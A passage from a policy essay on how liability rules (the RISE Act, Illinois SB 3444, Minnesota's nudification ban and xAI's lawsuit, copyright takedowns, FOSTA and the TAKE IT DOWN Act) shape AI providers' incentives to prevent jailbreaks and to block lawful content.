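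The bill would rarely apply to a jailbreak. A man who extracts sexual images of a neighbour is not serving a client, and accurate weapon instructions are not an "error" in the ordinary sense. But if a doctor bypassed a model's refusal to discuss a drug dose and received a false answer, the doctor might still be providing professional services, so the developer could claim immunity. The bill also doesn't require the person suing to be the client, so a stranger might lose a claim against the developer if a lawyer's AI tool produced a false accusation against them.

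The RISE Act's main weakness as a way to improve safeguards is that its conditions concern disclosure. A developer whose model failed half the time could qualify by disclosing that failure rate, unless a court called that reckless. Disclosure helps doctors decide whether to trust a product or choose another one, but it doesn't help a bystander. The duty to update begins when a developer "discovers" a failure, which gives developers a slight incentive not to look for failures, although revising a document takes little work. Because the bill lets developers withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, they might have to publish instructions that jailbreakers would find useful.

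An Illinois bill, SB 3444, came closer to addressing the most dangerous jailbreaks. It would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. It also covered cases where AI helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or did not publish a safety protocol. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

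Munis found nothing in the bill to enforce the published safety plan. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". His criticism is fair, since publishing a plan costs far less than carrying it out. One economic argument for treating catastrophes separately is that no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of an award larger than that won't make it more careful. That argument supports inspections and minimum standards before release, but it doesn't justify excusing a company from damages it can afford. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the legislature's page for *SB3444*, and it had not passed.

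Ball proposes a more demanding exchange. Government would license several private regulators to set safety standards and audit AI companies every year. A certified company would not be liable in tort for other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a regulator became too lax, government could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection. This would give companies a reason to avoid the most lenient regulators.

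Ball argues for replacing tort liability by comparing AI to telephones and electricity, whose suppliers generally aren't liable for crimes that customers commit with them. Ball also argues that general intelligence has so many uses that almost any harm becomes foreseeable, and that juries would end up writing safety policy by accident. The comparison is weaker for a jailbroken chatbot, because the provider's model produces the libel or image itself. The argument about juries is stronger, because two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same filter.

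The audits are the proposal's main advantage over the RISE Act, because an auditor can check whether safeguards work, not only whether the company has described them. Audits could also make testing safer for the company, as long as it could report a weakness to the auditor without losing its certificate. Victims would bear the remaining harm, as they do under negligence. In the example, that harm is $4m a year if the auditors require strong safeguards and $10m if they accept basic ones.

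## What did providers do when the rules changed?

When Minnesota made AI companies liable for realistic fake nudes that users make of real people, xAI disabled that capability for users in the state and kept the rest of Grok's image editor running. This is the closest thing to a test of how a provider responds to strict liability, but it involves one company, lasted two months, and is known mostly from a lawsuit. Better data exist on older changes to the law on websites. Those changes generally led hosts to remove material faster, including some lawful material, and led at least one large site to close a whole section.

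### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota enacted House File 1606 in May 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Three women had told a committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them and of dozens of others. The law took effect on 1 August.

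Minnesota's nudification law forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. Nudifying a picture means making a version that shows an intimate body part the original did not show, realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person depicted. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, intimate parts include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so an image can break the law without showing full nudity. The state gives the example of software redrawing a fully clothed person in a Speedo.

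A company can owe up to $500,000 per violation, and Gizmodo interprets a violation as each time somebody accesses a deepfake. At that rate, twenty images could cost a company $10m. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

According to xAI, as reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), Minnesota's ban makes a company liable if a user manages to create a prohibited image, even if the company neither knew about the image nor intended anyone to make it. The law has no safe harbour for companies with good safeguards, so a company is as liable for an image that took a jailbreak as for one that a user got by asking directly.

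Minnesota's law exempts tools that require technical skill from the user. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), inferred that the law targets tools that automate image-making. Someone can still alter a photograph by hand in Photoshop, because the statute protects a human creator's "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment".

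This exemption is harder to apply when the user is a skilled jailbreaker. If Grok's safeguards were so good that only an expert could get it to produce a nude image, xAI could argue that Grok required technical skill and was therefore exempt. If a court agreed, companies with strong safeguards would get a protection that the legislature left out of the law.

The argument would probably fail, because the expert uses skill to defeat the refusal, but the model still draws the body. The state describes the banned technology as so automatic that the user's technical and artistic contributions are irrelevant. An expert might also need a week to write a jailbreak that someone with no skill can then paste in seconds.

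### Would near-perfect safeguards be enough?

xAI objects that the law punishes even companies that prohibit nudification and enforce the prohibition. A provider that stopped 999,999 attempts out of a million could still owe $500,000 for the last one. If the aim is to make companies improve their safeguards, it seems odd to give the most careful company no defence.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points to the account suspensions and child abuse reports that xAI cites as proof that it enforces its rules. The state argues that xAI clearly knows how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok but has failed to stop them, and that it cannot ignore the problem.

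This is a fair criticism of Grok as it was, but it does not address the objection about a company with near-perfect controls. It is also easier to detect an illegal image after a user has made it than to prevent it. The state gives a better reply elsewhere in the same document, noting that xAI admits it can disable the feature selectively. A company that finds the penalties unbearable can stop offering the feature. However, a block on nudification is itself a safeguard that a jailbreaker might get past.

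### What xAI changed for Minnesota users

xAI told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions to Grok Imagine, its image tool, that apply only there. It also reported an increase of more than 10% in its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

These changes fit the prediction that a company facing $500,000 for every successful jailbreak will withdraw the feature. But xAI withdrew much less than a whole image editor. It could at least roughly separate nudification from the rest of the product, and it could treat users in Minnesota differently from those in the rest of the country.

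xAI had considered restrictions by location before. After the wave of Grok images in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an announcement that Grok would block people from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing wherever that was illegal. Minnesota's law may therefore have changed where xAI applied an existing policy more than it changed what the company was willing to do.

The 10% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts Grok blocked before. If it had been blocking 50 in every 1,000, a 10% increase would mean only five more. The figure also doesn't show how many of the additional blocked prompts were unlawful. A filter strict enough to avoid a $500,000 penalty will probably also block some requests for ordinary holiday pictures.

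There is also no comparison group. If moderation rose by 10% in Wisconsin over the same weeks, a general update to Grok would be a better explanation than the law. xAI had a reason to emphasise the increase, since it was trying to persuade a judge that the law was hurting its business.

The number of blocked prompts doesn't measure how much harm was avoided, because some users may have given up while others may have switched to an app designed for undressing people. According to material cited in the state's filing from RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, more than 24 million people used such apps in a single month. If most of Grok's blocked users moved to one of them, the law did little for the people in the photographs, even though it changed Grok considerably.

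Outside Minnesota, companies have responded to the threat of liability in other ways. The state's lawyers, citing *Wired*, reported that SpaceX had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok's images and other claims. xAI has also begun suing users. Neither response makes the model harder to jailbreak, although large expected losses give the company a reason to improve its safeguards.

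### xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and two days later asked for an emergency order blocking it. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he reasoned that a company which waits nearly three months to challenge a law probably does not face immediate harm.

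The US Justice Department then intervened. It took no position on whether Frank should block the law during the lawsuit, but argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

On 4 September, Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until he decided the case. He again relied on xAI's delay and found that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex", and he left them for later. xAI's changes to Grok did not help its case. The state had argued that any financial harm was minor because xAI could adjust the tool, and Frank was not convinced that serious losses were imminent. A company that adapts quickly to a new law can make it harder for itself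 to get the law suspended.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold during the appeal. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay and cited Grok's "rigorous protections" against such images. The court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is a poor guide to whether the law is constitutional. The judges may have doubted the law itself or only disagreed with Frank about the delay.

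The pause could also produce better evidence. If xAI restored the features in Minnesota, its moderation figures from before August, from the two months when the law was in force, and from after the pause would be much more useful than a single percentage.

xAI pleaded only First Amendment grounds, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. It argues that the law restricts speech based on its content and is overbroad, meaning it prohibits too much lawful expression along with the unlawful. One example it gives is a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman. The state replies that parody is exempt because no reasonable person would think it real, and that people can make such pictures with other tools. The parody argument is weaker for a convincing picture of a shirtless politician, which viewers may well believe.

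xAI did not plead Section 230, although that statute overrides inconsistent state laws. It would have had to argue that the images are information provided by its users. Its complaint comes close to this when it describes Grok's output as images and videos "that users create". But a company that attributes the images entirely to its users has more trouble claiming that they are its own speech.

The state used that difficulty to argue that xAI has no free speech interest at stake because Grok merely helps users create content. It quoted *Dyroff*, in which the Ninth Circuit had protected a website under Section 230. If xAI later raises Section 230 against Minnesota, it can quote the state's own argument, though the state could still rely on the material contribution test.

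### Mistaken copyright notices

Since 1998, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act has given hosts a safe harbour from damages for their users' infringements if they remove material promptly after a proper notice from the copyright owner and meet some other conditions. The user can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material unless the owner sues.

Hosts risk large damages if they ignore a valid notice but almost nothing if they remove a lawful post in good faith, so one would expect them to remove too much. How much lawful material they remove depends partly on how often the notices are wrong.

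For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield took a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests made over six months, most of them to Google's search engine. In about 4% of the requests, the material the sender wanted removed clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Nearly 30% were questionable, for example because the material might have been fair use. Automated systems had generated most of the requests.

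These percentages measure the senders' mistakes, and Google may have rejected some of the bad requests. A "questionable" request can also turn out to be valid. But the researchers also interviewed online services, and some admitted removing material when they were unsure about a claim because they feared liability.

A small Dutch experiment tested hosts more directly. In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained to them on behalf of an invented copyright society. Seven removed the text, though the sample is too small for a reliable percentage. The providers also operated under European rules, but the text's age should have been easy to notice.

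Liability after notice makes hosts act but gives them little reason to check whether the complaint is right. A model provider that had to block any accusation a complainant called false would also have little reason to check. Volokh and Feng try to avoid this problem by letting the provider examine the complaint first, though that review costs more than deleting a link.

### FOSTA and the end of Craigslist personals

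In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 by passing the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. It allowed some civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking to proceed despite Section 230. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its American personals section within two days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said the legal risk of keeping the section open would jeopardise its other services. Most people who used the section to look for a partner had nothing to do with trafficking. The new crime required intent, which prosecutors would have struggled to prove against a site that tried to keep prostitution out. Craigslist closed the section anyway because it was worth less to the company than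 the cost of testing the law in court.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new offence by March 2021, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Prosecutors had found that they could rely on older laws, including those against money laundering and racketeering. After 2018 some platforms moved abroad and the market split up among more sites, which made it harder for the police to collect evidence.

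It is difficult to attribute all of this to FOSTA, because the authorities seized Backpage, the main site for such advertisements, under existing law five days before the president signed the bill. That seizure alone could have scattered the market. *Erased* (2020), a survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, has the same problem. About 72% of the sex workers who answered online reported more economic instability after the seizure and FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was also small and self-selected.

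The Craigslist decision is easier to interpret because of its timing and the company's explanation. It shows that a cautious company may withdraw a lawful service even when liability requires knowledge or intent. Minnesota's law required neither, yet xAI withdrew less, probably in part because it could block one kind of image editing, whereas Craigslist could not easily distinguish an advertisement for prostitution from a lonely person's message. A provider whose model writes text about private individuals is more like Craigslist, because a filter can't distinguish a true accusation from a false one.

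### The 48-hour rule

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties, and victims can't use them to sue a platform for damages.

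An experiment from before the Act suggests that a legal duty of this kind can make a large difference. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright infringements and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, and none of the others during the three-week study.

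Since the images were similar, the difference probably came from the reporting route. X risked losing its safe harbour if it ignored a copyright notice, while only its own policy required it to respond to the other reports. The study covered one platform and images that few people saw, so its results don't show how every company will respond to the new deadline.

The copyright studies also suggest that platforms will remove some lawful images by mistake. The Act protects a platform that does so in good faith, and it has no equivalent of the copyright counter-notice. A politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph could report it as an intimate image, and a platform with 48 hours to decide would have little reason to keep it up.

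The Act also does little to stop people from making images. A user who jailbreaks a model and keeps the result on his own computer has published nothing, so no platform has anything to remove. xAI nevertheless cites the Act as one of the less restrictive laws that make Minnesota's ban unnecessary. The state answers that someone must find an image before it can be removed, and it compares removal to setting out buckets instead of stopping a leak. The state is right that the Act cannot prevent an image from being made, but most of the damage usually comes from circulation, and Minnesota's law cannot take down a picture that someone made on a home computer and posted online.

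### How far does evidence about hosts apply to models?

The evidence about hosts' incentives applies fairly well to model providers. Both earn little from any one post or answer but can face a large penalty for a bad one, so both will tend to block too much. xAI's increase in moderation is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

The percentages Urban and her colleagues reported, including the nearly 30% of notices that were questionable, can't be used to estimate how many of a provider's refusals would be questionable. They measure how often copyright owners and their software sent bad notices. A model's filter makes different mistakes, for different reasons, and usually acts before anyone has complained.

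Excessive blocking by models may also be harder to detect than mistaken notices, which Urban's team could study because Google and other companies sent copies to a public archive. Normally only the provider and the user have a record of a refused prompt, and the user may just rephrase the request. But a refusal harms most users less than losing a website or a source of income would, because they can often get a similar picture elsewhere.

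Hosts and providers differ most in what they can do after a complaint. X could comply with a copyright notice by deleting one image, while a provider has to keep its model from making the image again. How quickly hosts delete material is therefore weak evidence of how quickly providers could do this.

When a provider faces a heavy penalty that its safeguards cannot reliably prevent, Craigslist's withdrawal is probably a better guide to its response than the copyright studies are. Once the provider has withdrawn the feature, it can stop paying for better safeguards, and some users will go to services that never had safeguards. To find out whether a law protected anyone, regulators would need to count victims' reports across all services, in places with and without the law, before and after it took effect.
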